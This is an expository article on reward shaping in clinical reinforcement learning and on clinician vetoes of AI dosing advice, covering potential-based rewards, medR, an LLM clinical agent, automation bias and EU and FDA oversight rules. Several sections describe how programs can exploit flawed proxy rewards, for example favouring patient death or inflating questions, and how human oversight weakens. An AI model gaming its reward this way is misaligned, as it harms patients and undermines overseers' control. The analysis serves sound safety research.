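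Smaller departures from the formula can also open a loophole. Designers may want to limit the effect of large changes so that one odd laboratory result doesn't dominate, for instance by rewarding the hyperbolic tangent of each fall in lactate. If lactate falls by 1 in each of four steps, the total reward is $4 \times 0.76$, or about 3 points. If it then rises by 4 in a single step, the penalty is only about 1 point. The policy gains about 2 points although lactate is back where it started, so this reward can favor slow improvements followed by sudden relapses.

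The condition on the final potential is easiest to see with two patients who both start at 10:

| Course | Changes during the stay | Last step, to a potential of zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers to 2 and goes home | +8 | +2 | +10 |
| Worsens to 15 and dies | −5 | +15 | +10 |

The fifteen points for a death just cancel the points that came before, so the two patients' totals differ only by the survival reward.

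Unless the final potential is set to zero, the program is also rewarded for a low final score. Suppose survival is worth +100 and death −100. Treatment X saves 82% of patients and leaves an average final score of 8, counting those who die. Treatment Y saves 80% and leaves an average of 2. With the final potential at zero, the outcome and shaping rewards total 64 + 10 = 74 for X and 60 + 10 = 70 for Y. Otherwise, they total 64 + 2 = 66 for X and 60 + 8 = 68 for Y, so the program picks Y and two more patients in every hundred die.

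In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) require only that the potential be zero at the end of a course, provided courses have a finite length. Any constant would do in place of zero if there were no discounting, but with discounting a constant would be worth more in a short stay than in a long one. Müller and Kudenko add that the potential may change over time without breaking the guarantee. In hospital data, the "end" is often just where the researchers stopped the record, perhaps after 72 hours with the patient still in bed. If they attach the survival reward there, the potential has to be zero there too.

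### Which published rewards pass?

Few clinical rewards meet these conditions. The AI Clinician and VentAI, a ventilator system that also aimed to reduce 90-day mortality, reward only the outcome, so they have no intermediate rewards to check. The penalties that Festor and colleagues added for dangerous doses don't meet the conditions and aren't meant to, because a safety penalty is supposed to change which policy is best.

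The reward that Yan and colleagues used for sepsis, 1 divided by the SOFA score, fails because it rewards a patient's state instead of a change in that state. A patient who stays at a score of 2 for 18 windows earns 9 points, while one who reaches that score at once and goes home after four windows earns 2. The reward also has no term for survival, so there is no original goal to preserve. Xu and colleagues criticise rewards of this type, such as a point for every hour with blood pressure in a target range. In their comparison, rewards that mixed survival with intermediate scores tracked survival well but did poorly on a measure of efficient treatment. They take this as a sign that a program would keep patients in a safe state without moving them towards discharge. That is plausible, though the measure is based on how the rewards score doctors' past treatment, not on what a program does.

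Rewarding changes in a severity score comes closer to leaving the goal unchanged. DeepVent, another ventilator system, added an intermediate reward based on a modified APACHE II severity score. Such a reward preserves the goal only if it equals the discounted change in the score and the score is counted as zero in the final state. Shirali and colleagues avoided the problem by using SOFA and lactate only to rule treatments out.

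Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, made the most thorough attempt to find out how much the mixture matters. They used records from 25 Dutch intensive-care units to learn ventilator settings for patients with COVID-19. Every hour, the program chose the fraction of oxygen in the air and the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths.

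The study's intermediate reward was based on the ratio of oxygen pressure in the blood to the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, and on dead space, the share of each breath that takes no part in gas exchange. Since doctors don't agree on targets for either, the reward mainly used changes from one measurement to the next. The final reward combined mortality, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. Length of stay stood in for quality of life, on which the study had too little data.

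Rewarding changes is a good start, but plain changes don't cancel once the program discounts later rewards. Dropping $\gamma$ from the formula for $F$ gives the total

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t) + \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)$$

The average admission lasted 12.8 days, or about 307 hourly decisions. Over that length, with a discount factor of 0.99, the middle term carries 95% of the weight. A reward that seems to be for improvement would in effect be for good average readings over the stay, especially in the first few days. Whether this applies to Roggeveen and colleagues' reward depends on how their formula handles discounting and the end of the stay.

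They trained 69,120 models on data from 1,118 admissions, using six weights from 0.25 to 8 for the intermediate reward relative to the final one. Each model gave two policies. One always took the action with the highest estimated value, and the other could move each setting by only one level at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well when judged by the weighting used to train them. The researchers then judged those policies by the other five weightings, and only 9,635 (56%) still did well.

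If the intermediate reward had been a true potential difference, all six weightings would have ranked the policies in the same order, because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential. The 44% that failed therefore suggest that the intermediate reward was changing the goal. Some of the failures may come from chance instead, because picking the best eighth of 138,240 policies from noisy estimates will include many that were only lucky. Roggeveen and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause.

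Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The test works only if each part of the reward is desirable by itself, as they point out, and no weighting can reveal a harm that neither part measures. When they inspected the surviving policies by hand, they found that one of the top-scoring models was biased against a particular combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure, which they thought could disqualify it from clinical use.

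### A language model writes the reward

Xu and colleagues deliberately give up the guarantee of keeping the optimal policy. They argue that keeping it is worthwhile only if the original reward, here based on mortality, already describes ideal care. They doubt that it does, because a program rewarded only for survival may learn to use aggressive treatment that does harm in other ways.

Their system, medR, uses a large language model to select important measurements and write the reward as computer code. For each hour, the reward is

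$$r_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

The potential is higher when measurements are recent and close to healthy values, and it falls as the stay goes on. The cost $C$ rises with the dose. Survival is not rewarded directly, but it influences the reward's design because the language model receives each measurement's correlation with mortality when it selects measurements and writes the code. The researchers then choose among 20 candidate rewards, partly by how well each candidate's total reward correlates with survival and stable SOFA scores in the records.

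Adding up the rewards over a stay gives

$$G = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T, T) - \Phi(s_0, 0) - \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t C(a_t)$$

If the final potential were zero, the first term would disappear. The second depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, so the program could improve its return only by reducing the third, and the best policy would be to treat nobody. medR must therefore break the rule about the final potential, because the first term is the only one that rewards improving the patient's health.

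After a patient arrives, only their last condition affects the total reward for their health. A patient who spent two days in shock earns the same total as one who was stable throughout, if both arrived with the same potential and left at the same hour with the same readings. Xu and colleagues say that the design rewards improvement rather than stability. This is true of each hourly reward, but the total rewards neither.

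The sample code for sepsis shows how the terms compare. The potential lies between 0 and 1, and top doses of both drugs cost 0.5 an hour. Two hours of top doses therefore cost as much as the difference between the worst possible condition and perfect health. The potential also halves every 48 hours. With $\gamma = 0.99$, perfect health at the end of a 72-hour course is worth

$$0.99^{72} \times 0.5^{72/48} \approx 0.17$$

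Even in the final hour, top doses of both drugs reduce the reward by about 0.24. In a course of that length, an optimal policy under this code would never give them, even to a patient who would die without them.

The reward also has no term for death, and having recent readings can supply up to a third of the potential, whatever their values. Suppose a patient dies after 24 hours, just after a full set of measurements, with a potential of 0.35. The final term is then about 0.19, more than the 0.17 for a full recovery at 72 hours, and the dead patient incurs no further treatment costs.

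Xu and colleagues' trained policies may not behave like this. They used batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts the policy to actions doctors were more likely to choose, and this probably helped a lot to keep the policies sensible. The printed code also refers to a component that it never defines, so it may differ from the code they ran. Still, the sample illustrates what the potential-based form no longer guarantees without the survival reward. The researchers describe the treatment cost as the Lagrangian form of a constrained problem, but they set $\lambda$ without deriving it from a limit on treatment, so the cost is an ordinary penalty.

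### How large are medR's gains?

Xu and colleagues tested medR on records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving continuous dialysis. They report that it scored 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the clinicians. The scores come from weighted importance sampling with a reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so they don't measure survival. The table shows the scores and 95% intervals for medR and the best of the other rewards in each task.

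| Task | Clinicians | Best other reward | medR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | −54.50 | −13.12 (−14.03 to −12.24), SOFA-based | −12.37 (−13.12 to −11.63) |
| Ventilation | −56.94 | −20.72 (−22.89 to −18.82), language model as judge | −18.96 (−20.77 to −17.13) |
| Dialysis | −87.61 | −34.95 (−51.31 to −17.35), survival only | −34.73 (−52.70 to −16.53) |

The percentages are reductions in a negative score that has no natural zero. Adding 50 points to every patient's score would not change the policies, but the clinicians' sepsis score would become −4.5 and medR's would become 37.6, and the percentage reduction would be meaningless.

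The comparison with other rewards is more useful, and medR's advantage over them is small. The intervals overlap in all three tasks. For dialysis, a plain reward for survival did almost as well. Agreement with doctors on the treatment of sepsis survivors was 27.7% for medR and 27.5% for the SOFA-based reward.

Removing parts of the system provides a third kind of evidence. In sepsis, removing the potential difference lowered the correlation between total reward and the survival measure from 0.68 to 0.44. This is fair evidence for scoring changes in a patient's condition rather than the condition itself. But the correlation was calculated from the rewards that doctors' past treatment would have earned. In the diabetes simulator, a proxy with a positive correlation of that kind still led to much worse treatment once a program optimised it.

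### Paying an artificial clinician for its questions

Intermediate rewards can be given for gathering information, not only for changes in the patient's condition. Murphy and Saenz (2026) did this with a language model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on three invented tasks: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing the intensity of an anticoagulant. In each task, the model could ask whether the patient had a certain finding, such as a side effect, or stop and choose an action.

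A simulator gives yes-or-no answers. Because the researchers set the probabilities and the value of every action themselves, they could calculate the best possible strategy and compare the model with it. No patients or clinicians took part, and no clinical experts had checked the values.

The outcome reward is the value $U$ of the final action minus 0.03 for each question. The denser version adds credit for reducing uncertainty about the patient's hidden condition:

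$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t) = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda\,(H_0 - H_{\text{end}})$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the condition is certain. The credits cancel just as potentials do, with $\Phi = -H$ and no discounting, leaving a reward for being less uncertain at the end. The final potential is zero only if no uncertainty remains, so the credit can change the best strategy, and Murphy and Saenz do not claim otherwise.

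In this experiment, the invariant version would have had no effect. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, generates eight dialogues for the same case, adds up the reward for each whole dialogue, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the final potential were zero, all eight would gain the same constant, which would cancel out when they were compared. Any benefit therefore came from training the model towards a different goal, which rewarded information for its own sake.

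Murphy and Saenz judged all the models by the original outcome reward, without the credit. For chest and abdominal pain, they trained each version three times, with $\lambda = 0.2$:

| | Before training | Outcome reward | With credit for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.251 | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.313 ± 0.024 |
| Average value in high-risk cases | 0.160 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 0.157 ± 0.057 |
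| Moderate-risk cases with a near-optimal result in at least one of 12 attempts | 26% | 38% ± 18 | 67% ± 10 |
| Questions per case | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The model trained on outcomes improved its average partly by asking fewer questions, and did worse on emergencies. Giving credit for information produced a higher average and a clear improvement in moderate-risk cases, but in emergencies it only brought the model back to its performance before training. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the results for emergencies are very weak evidence. Requiring only one success in 12 attempts is also a lenient standard for a clinical system, and the model given this credit still asked far fewer questions than the best strategy, which needs about 3.9.

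The denser reward did not win everywhere. On the anticoagulant task, Murphy and Saenz varied its strength, in single training runs:

| $\lambda$ | Questions per case | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best strategy asks about 2.8 questions. A useful question reduces the entropy by about 0.33, which adds 0.033 to the reward at $\lambda = 0.1$, just enough to offset the penalty for asking. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it adds 0.066, so asking increases the total reward even when no answer could change the treatment. The setting that produced the right number of questions also lowered the average value, although there was little to gain from asking in this task.

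For repeat prescriptions, the model first learned from worked examples. Further training with either reward raised the average value but made the model ask fewer questions, and the value in high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032 with the outcome reward and 0.043 with the denser credit reward. Across the three tasks, the denser reward had a clearly higher average in only one. On the anticoagulant task, its best setting beat the outcome reward by just 0.002, in a single run. The more general finding, that the average can rise while care worsens for the few patients in most danger, held in both tasks where training began with careful questioning or left room for it.

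### A wrong goal and biased records

Xu and colleagues are right that invariance preserves a bad goal as well as a good one. In the invented sepsis example, a reward for survival alone selects the harmful policy B, and adding any potential that ends at zero does not change that. Lowering the potential when a patient's kidneys begin to fail would not account for the missing harm, because the program would lose points at that moment and regain them at the end of the stay, with no net loss. The designer has to include the harm in the reward itself or in a constraint.

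The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a program learning from a limited set of records may never find. A potential-based reward cannot improve on an exact calculation either. The AI Clinician solved its table of 750 states completely, so adding such a reward would have led to the same recommendations. Any benefit can only come in systems that stop before reaching the exact answer, such as neural networks trained for a few passes through the data.

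Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program given this kind of extra reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive it but starts with the potential added to its estimated values. A good potential therefore gives the program a head start. Müller and Kudenko argue that a poor one only makes the head start smaller, which is reasonable for their simulated robots because they can keep trying actions until the initial guess no longer matters.

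A program learning from hospital records can't try doses itself, so if doctors never gave some dose in a certain state, no update ever corrects that dose's starting value. Two potentials that both satisfy the theorem can then lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose the doses that doctors did give the sickest patients have an estimated value of −20, meaning 40% survival. If the program starts all its estimates at zero and considers every dose, a potential of −10 will make it treat the untried dose as though it were worth −10, and prefer it. With a potential of −30, the program will avoid that dose.

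The extra reward also doesn't correct for reasons for choosing a dose that are missing from the chart. Among the 200 patients with identical charts, 42% of those on the high dose died, against 18% on the low dose, although the dose made no difference. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the estimated values are 16 for the high dose and 64 for the low dose. All 200 patients have the same starting potential, so the extra reward shifts both estimates equally. If their SOFA score is 10, the estimates become 26 and 74, and the low dose still looks 48 points better.

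## Whether doctors refuse bad recommendations

In the example of 200 patients with identical charts, the program would recommend the low dose for everyone even if the high dose saved some of the sicker patients. With a veto, a doctor who can see at the bedside which patients are sicker could refuse the low dose for those who need more.

A veto corrects a harmful recommendation only if the doctor notices the error, has the time and authority to act, and has a better treatment to give instead. If each of these steps succeeds nine times in ten, the veto corrects 73% of harmful recommendations. Vetoes can also cause harm, because doctors sometimes refuse good advice.

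Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are harmful, $v$ the share of those that doctors replace with something better, and $u$ the share of good recommendations that they refuse. If following a harmful recommendation does harm $c$ on average and refusing a good one does harm $b$, the residual harm per recommendation is

$$H = p\,(1-v)\,c + (1-p)\,u\,b$$

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are harmful. Following a harmful one causes 10 units of harm, and refusing a good one causes 1.

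| How doctors respond | Harm from bad advice followed | Harm from good advice refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Refuse 80% of bad advice and 20% of good | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| Refuse 2% of each, without checking | 490 | 19 | 509 |
| Refuse 90% of each, without checking | 50 | 855 | 905 |

Careful doctors reduce the harm by 42%, and most of the remaining harm comes from refusing good advice. But the same doctors would increase the harm from a safer program. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were harmful, accepting all of them would cause 100 units of harm, while the careful veto would cause 218. With these numbers, the veto helps only if more than about 24 in 1,000 recommendations are harmful. Doctors who refuse good and bad advice at the same rate do more harm than good in this example, however often they refuse.

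### Unsafe sepsis advice in a simulated ward

It is hard to learn from hospital records how well doctors can tell good advice from bad, because nobody knows which recommendations were harmful. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote the recommendations themselves for their study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The Imperial College London team, which included several of the researchers who had built the AI Clinician, recruited 38 intensive care doctors to work in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

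Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw the program's recommendation on a screen and chose again. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers told the doctors beforehand that the program had done well on old records but that nobody had tested it prospectively. They also asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

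| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |

Doctors would therefore have let about one unsafe recommendation in six go ahead. The 92% rejection rate in the study's abstract includes doctors who only asked for another opinion and did not stop the dose. Counting those cases as rejections is slightly generous, because a senior colleague may not be free, and the senior doctors in the study failed to stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations.

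With these rates, the harm in the invented example falls from 500 units to about 360, and more than three-quarters of the remaining harm comes from doctors refusing good advice. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because sepsis has no agreed correct dose, and a doctor who refused a safe recommendation may have replaced it with something equally good. If all such refusals were harmless, the total would be 85 units.

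The lack of an agreed dose also makes moderate errors hard to catch. Among the 19 doctors whose eye movements the team could track, the first choice of fluid rate differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 mL an hour, so a recommendation 200 mL an hour too high would look like ordinary disagreement between doctors. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how often doctors would stop bad advice, because they counted only extreme doses as unsafe.

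Doctors are even less likely to refuse an error that they commonly make themselves. The retrained AI Clinician, like the doctors in the records, often left very low blood pressure untreated. If that practice is harmful, few doctors would notice anything wrong with the recommendation.

Doctors can also be influenced by advice they refuse. They changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from the doctors' first choices, and doctors moved about the same fraction of the way towards them as towards safe doses. They still ended up far from the unsafe dose. The doctors who moved most tended to ask for help, which is reassuring if help is available.

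The conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, and they committed to a dose before seeing the advice. The researchers then asked them directly whether they would stop it, which nobody does on a normal ward. A third of the advice was unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. However, a mannequin gives a doctor less information than a real patient does.

Colleagues can weaken a veto too. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script that argued for following the recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted advice they had intended to reject. The sample is too small to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

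### Whether explanations help

Designers often hope that an explanation will help a doctor spot a bad recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues in the Imperial College group first studied how explanations affect doses in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). They gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 sepsis cases each on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a program's recommendation, or the recommendation with a list of the variables that most influenced it.

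The program's advice changed fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour without the explanation and 85 mL an hour with it. Vasopressor doses changed by 0.05 µg/kg/min in both cases. Because the recommendations were not deliberately unsafe, the experiment could show how much advice influences doctors but not whether explanations protect patients. Some doctors said the listed variables made no physiological sense, which may be why the explanations made little difference.

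The simulated ward provided a better test because some of the advice there was dangerous. The screen showed four explanations at once, including the predicted change in short-term mortality and the most influential past cases. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted how often the 19 doctors fixed their gaze on each part of the room. The screen drew an average of 962 fixations with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice, but most of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real.

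The doctors also did not look back at the monitor or chart more often after unsafe advice. They probably recognised an unsafe dose mainly because it was far from the one they had just chosen. This works for extreme errors but gives little protection when the doctor's own dose is also wrong.

What doctors say about explanations does not reliably predict how they use them. The doctors in the eye-tracking study rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four types were unrelated to how much they looked at each. In the interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), several clinicians said that explanations could prompt safety checks. One senior doctor said that they would reconsider if given a plausible explanation. That is useful if the program is right, but a wrong recommendation can also have a plausible explanation. Zhao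 warns that an explanation produced after a recommendation may sound convincing without reflecting its real cause.

### Insulin dosing for hospital patients

Researchers have tested a veto with real patients in type 2 diabetes, where a wrong dose shows up in blood glucose within hours. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a program on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One part learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin, and another learned to choose doses by trying them on these predictions. The reward dropped to its minimum when glucose fell below 70 mg/dL, and the training also penalised doses that differed from those doctors had given.

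The researchers then used the program to treat 16 patients in a Shanghai hospital for up to five days. Doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and could adopt or reject each recommendation. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger trial that randomly assigned 149 patients in three hospitals to dosing either by a program with a doctor's approval or by senior specialists. This trial came partly from the same hospital department, but Ying and colleagues do not describe their program as reinforcement learning. "In range" in the table again means 70 to 180 mg/dL.

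| | Wang and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that doctors adopted | 90.2% | 752 of 760 (98.9%) |
| Time in range with the program | 61.4% on the first day, 85.5% on the last | 76.4% over five days |
| Time in range without the program | No comparison group | 73.6% over five days |
| Severe low glucose | None | None |

The program may have contributed little to the improvement in the smaller trial. The patients had come into hospital to get their glucose under control, they ate standard meals, and their doctors were adjusting their insulin anyway. The trial had no comparison group, so the effect of the program's advice is unknown.

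The randomised trial is much stronger evidence. Time in range was 2.7 percentage points higher with the program (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 6 points, so the program met their standard. The trial lasted only five days and excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, in whom insulin is harder to dose.

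The trial, however, provides very little evidence about how well the veto works. Doctors refused only eight recommendations, about 1%, so the results almost entirely reflect the program's own advice. Doctors may have accepted nearly all of that advice because it was good, or because they had stopped checking it.

Familiarity can also raise the adoption rate. Before the smaller trial, Wang and colleagues asked specialists to review 40 of the program's treatment plans, then to repeat the review after working with the program for at least two weeks. The share of plans the specialists adopted rose to 77.5%, which Wang and colleagues interpret as growing trust. The specialists may have learned that the program was reliable, or they may have got used to agreeing with it.

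### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test of this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

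The mammogram readers did much worse than the intensive care doctors, most of whom rejected the unsafe advice. The wrong mammogram ratings were probably more plausible than the extreme doses, and the intensive care doctors had already chosen a dose of their own. The mammogram study's comparison also exaggerates the damage from wrong advice, because it compares readers given wrong suggestions with readers helped by correct ones.

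Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), describes a simulated diagnostic study that avoids this problem by comparing advice with no advice. The 223 healthcare professionals did much better with correct advice than with no advice, and worse with wrong advice. The review adds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

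Training seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that more advanced training greatly reduced automation bias on written breast-imaging cases, but only 20 trainee doctors took part. In the simulated ward, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe advice and senior doctors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Junior doctors asked for another opinion much more often, 70% of the time compared with 28% for senior doctors.

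Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it gained only a small part of that advantage. Some may have rejected correct answers, and others may not have asked the right questions.

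Doctors who receive frequent warnings may start to dismiss them all out of habit, including the few that matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode a median of 87% of alerts about drug interactions, with rates from 49% to 96% across health systems. Many of these overrides were probably justified. At one hospital in the same review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classified 92% of the alerts as clinically insignificant.

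Clinicians who override an alert do not necessarily disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of them. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They chose a different dose in only 11. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against treating overrides as a direct measure of fatigue or unsafe care.

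A treatment program could produce a similar workload. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, one recommendation per patient every four hours makes 120 a day. If 5% are harmful, doctors have to find six bad recommendations among 114 good ones each day, alongside their other work. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a survey-based study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on self-assessment, and the busiest wards may differ in other ways, so the number of alerts may not be the cause.

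### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, an amending law moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and should apply to most software that recommends drug doses.

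US law addresses oversight indirectly, by exempting some software from regulation as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, among other conditions, the software must be intended to let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends disclosing information for this review, including the intended patients, the required data and a plain description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

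The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version in one respect, because it more explicitly allows software to offer a single recommendation instead of several options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

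The FDA will also consider how urgent a decision is and how far the software automates it, as another article in the National Law Review explains. A program for septic shock would probably count as a medical device, because a doctor may have only minutes to act on its advice. A program that recommends insulin once or twice a day has a better chance of exemption if it meets the other conditions.

Neither set of rules specifies how many bad recommendations clinicians must catch. Even if a company provided a stop button and a full description of the algorithm, doctors might still let one in six unsafe doses go ahead, as they did in the simulation. The European rule does require oversight to address the risk of overreliance. The American condition depends on what the software allows a clinician to review, and the eye-tracking results suggest that doctors may make little use of that opportunity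 when they most need it.

### How much to rely on a veto

The best reason for a veto is that doctors know things the records leave out, which the program can't use however its reward is changed. A doctor may know, for example, that a blood pressure reading is wrong because the patient was moving, or that the family has just asked for less aggressive treatment. Such knowledge may explain some of the decisions that Festor and colleagues counted as hazardous in their 2022 safety review of the AI Clinician.

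The same review also contains evidence against trusting doctors' exceptions. Very sick patients with high blood pressure were more likely to be on the maximum dose of vasopressor, and Festor and colleagues suggest that staff may have left some of them on it by mistake. Doctors also tended to give large volumes of fluid to patients who were already overloaded with fluid but producing little urine. This practice is common, but it may do harm without helping the kidneys. A veto would let doctors return to these habits even when a better program recommended something else.

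Accountability is another argument for a veto, because patients and families can ask a doctor to explain a treatment, and a hospital can investigate the decision. This is valuable if the doctor had a real chance to judge the recommendation. If she had a few seconds for each of 120 recommendations and no way to check them, the veto mainly determines who takes the blame.

The difficulty grows as programs improve. A program that treats sepsis better than doctors do must sometimes recommend doses they would not have chosen, and its mistakes will look unusual too. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Doctors have to accept some surprising advice to benefit from the program, but as they learn to do so, they lose the protection of the veto. For doses that are almost never right, a hard limit is safer than expecting a tired doctor to catch every one. The veto is more useful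 for exceptions that someone at the bedside can recognise.

A hospital also needs to know whether its veto works, which it cannot learn by counting refusals. Zhao points out that doctors who accept, change, delay or ignore a program's advice form a joint policy with it, and that researchers have to evaluate that joint policy. He recommends recording how the program presents its advice, how quickly clinicians respond and when they refer a decision to someone else. Response times could show that doctors are approving doses too quickly to have read them. To measure how many harmful recommendations doctors catch, a hospital would have to run regular simulations with known errors, preferably including moderate ones that look like ordinary clinical judgement.

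## Offering several treatments and learning from refusals

A doctor who refuses a recommended dose has to find a better one alone, and the program usually learns nothing from the refusal. A program could instead offer every treatment it rates close to the best and use each refusal to correct its reward.

### Every dose within a margin of the best

In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) proposed policies that list several near-optimal actions, because ordinary policies leave a user such as a doctor little room for judgement. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) called them "set-valued policies" and developed a way to learn them from data. Unlike the Pareto sets in the antipsychotic study, their sets of actions come from a single reward, survival.

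Nobody knows in advance which treatment on the list $\pi(s)$ the doctor will pick, so Tang and colleagues value the policy by the worst pick at every step:

$$V^\pi(s) = \min_{a \in \pi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

The policy is $\zeta$-optimal if $V^\pi(s) \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s)$ in every state, where $V^*$ is the best achievable value. With $\zeta = 0.05$, a doctor who always chose the worst treatment offered would still get at least 95% of that value.

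Listing the treatments within 5% of the best at each step doesn't achieve this. The 5% is calculated as if every later choice will be the best one, but later lists also contain weaker choices. Over 12 decisions, the worst case could fall to $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%, of the best value.

The learning rule of Tang and colleagues takes the later choices into account. Ordinary Q-learning first estimates $V^*$. The program then goes through the recorded steps again, lists the treatments in the next state that currently meet the threshold, and updates towards the worst of them:

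$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \pi(s')} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

If no treatment meets the threshold, the program uses the best one. A treatment that works only with exactly the right follow-up therefore gets a low value.

Tang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a unique solution if rewards are never negative and no patient can return to an earlier state. Patients do relapse, but adding the time to the state would satisfy the second condition.

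In a simulated maze, the rule found several routes to the goal and stayed within the margin. The simple 5%-style list went outside its margin at settings below 0.04, while offering only slightly more choice. In simulations where the program could return to earlier states, learning sometimes failed to converge when $\zeta$ was large or the discount factor was close to 1.

### Near-equivalent doses for sepsis

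For the clinical test, Tang and colleagues used data on 20,940 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. They used the AI Clinician's 750 patient groups, and 25 dose combinations with revised fluid levels. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. With $\zeta = 0.05$, half of the patient groups had more than one recommended dose.

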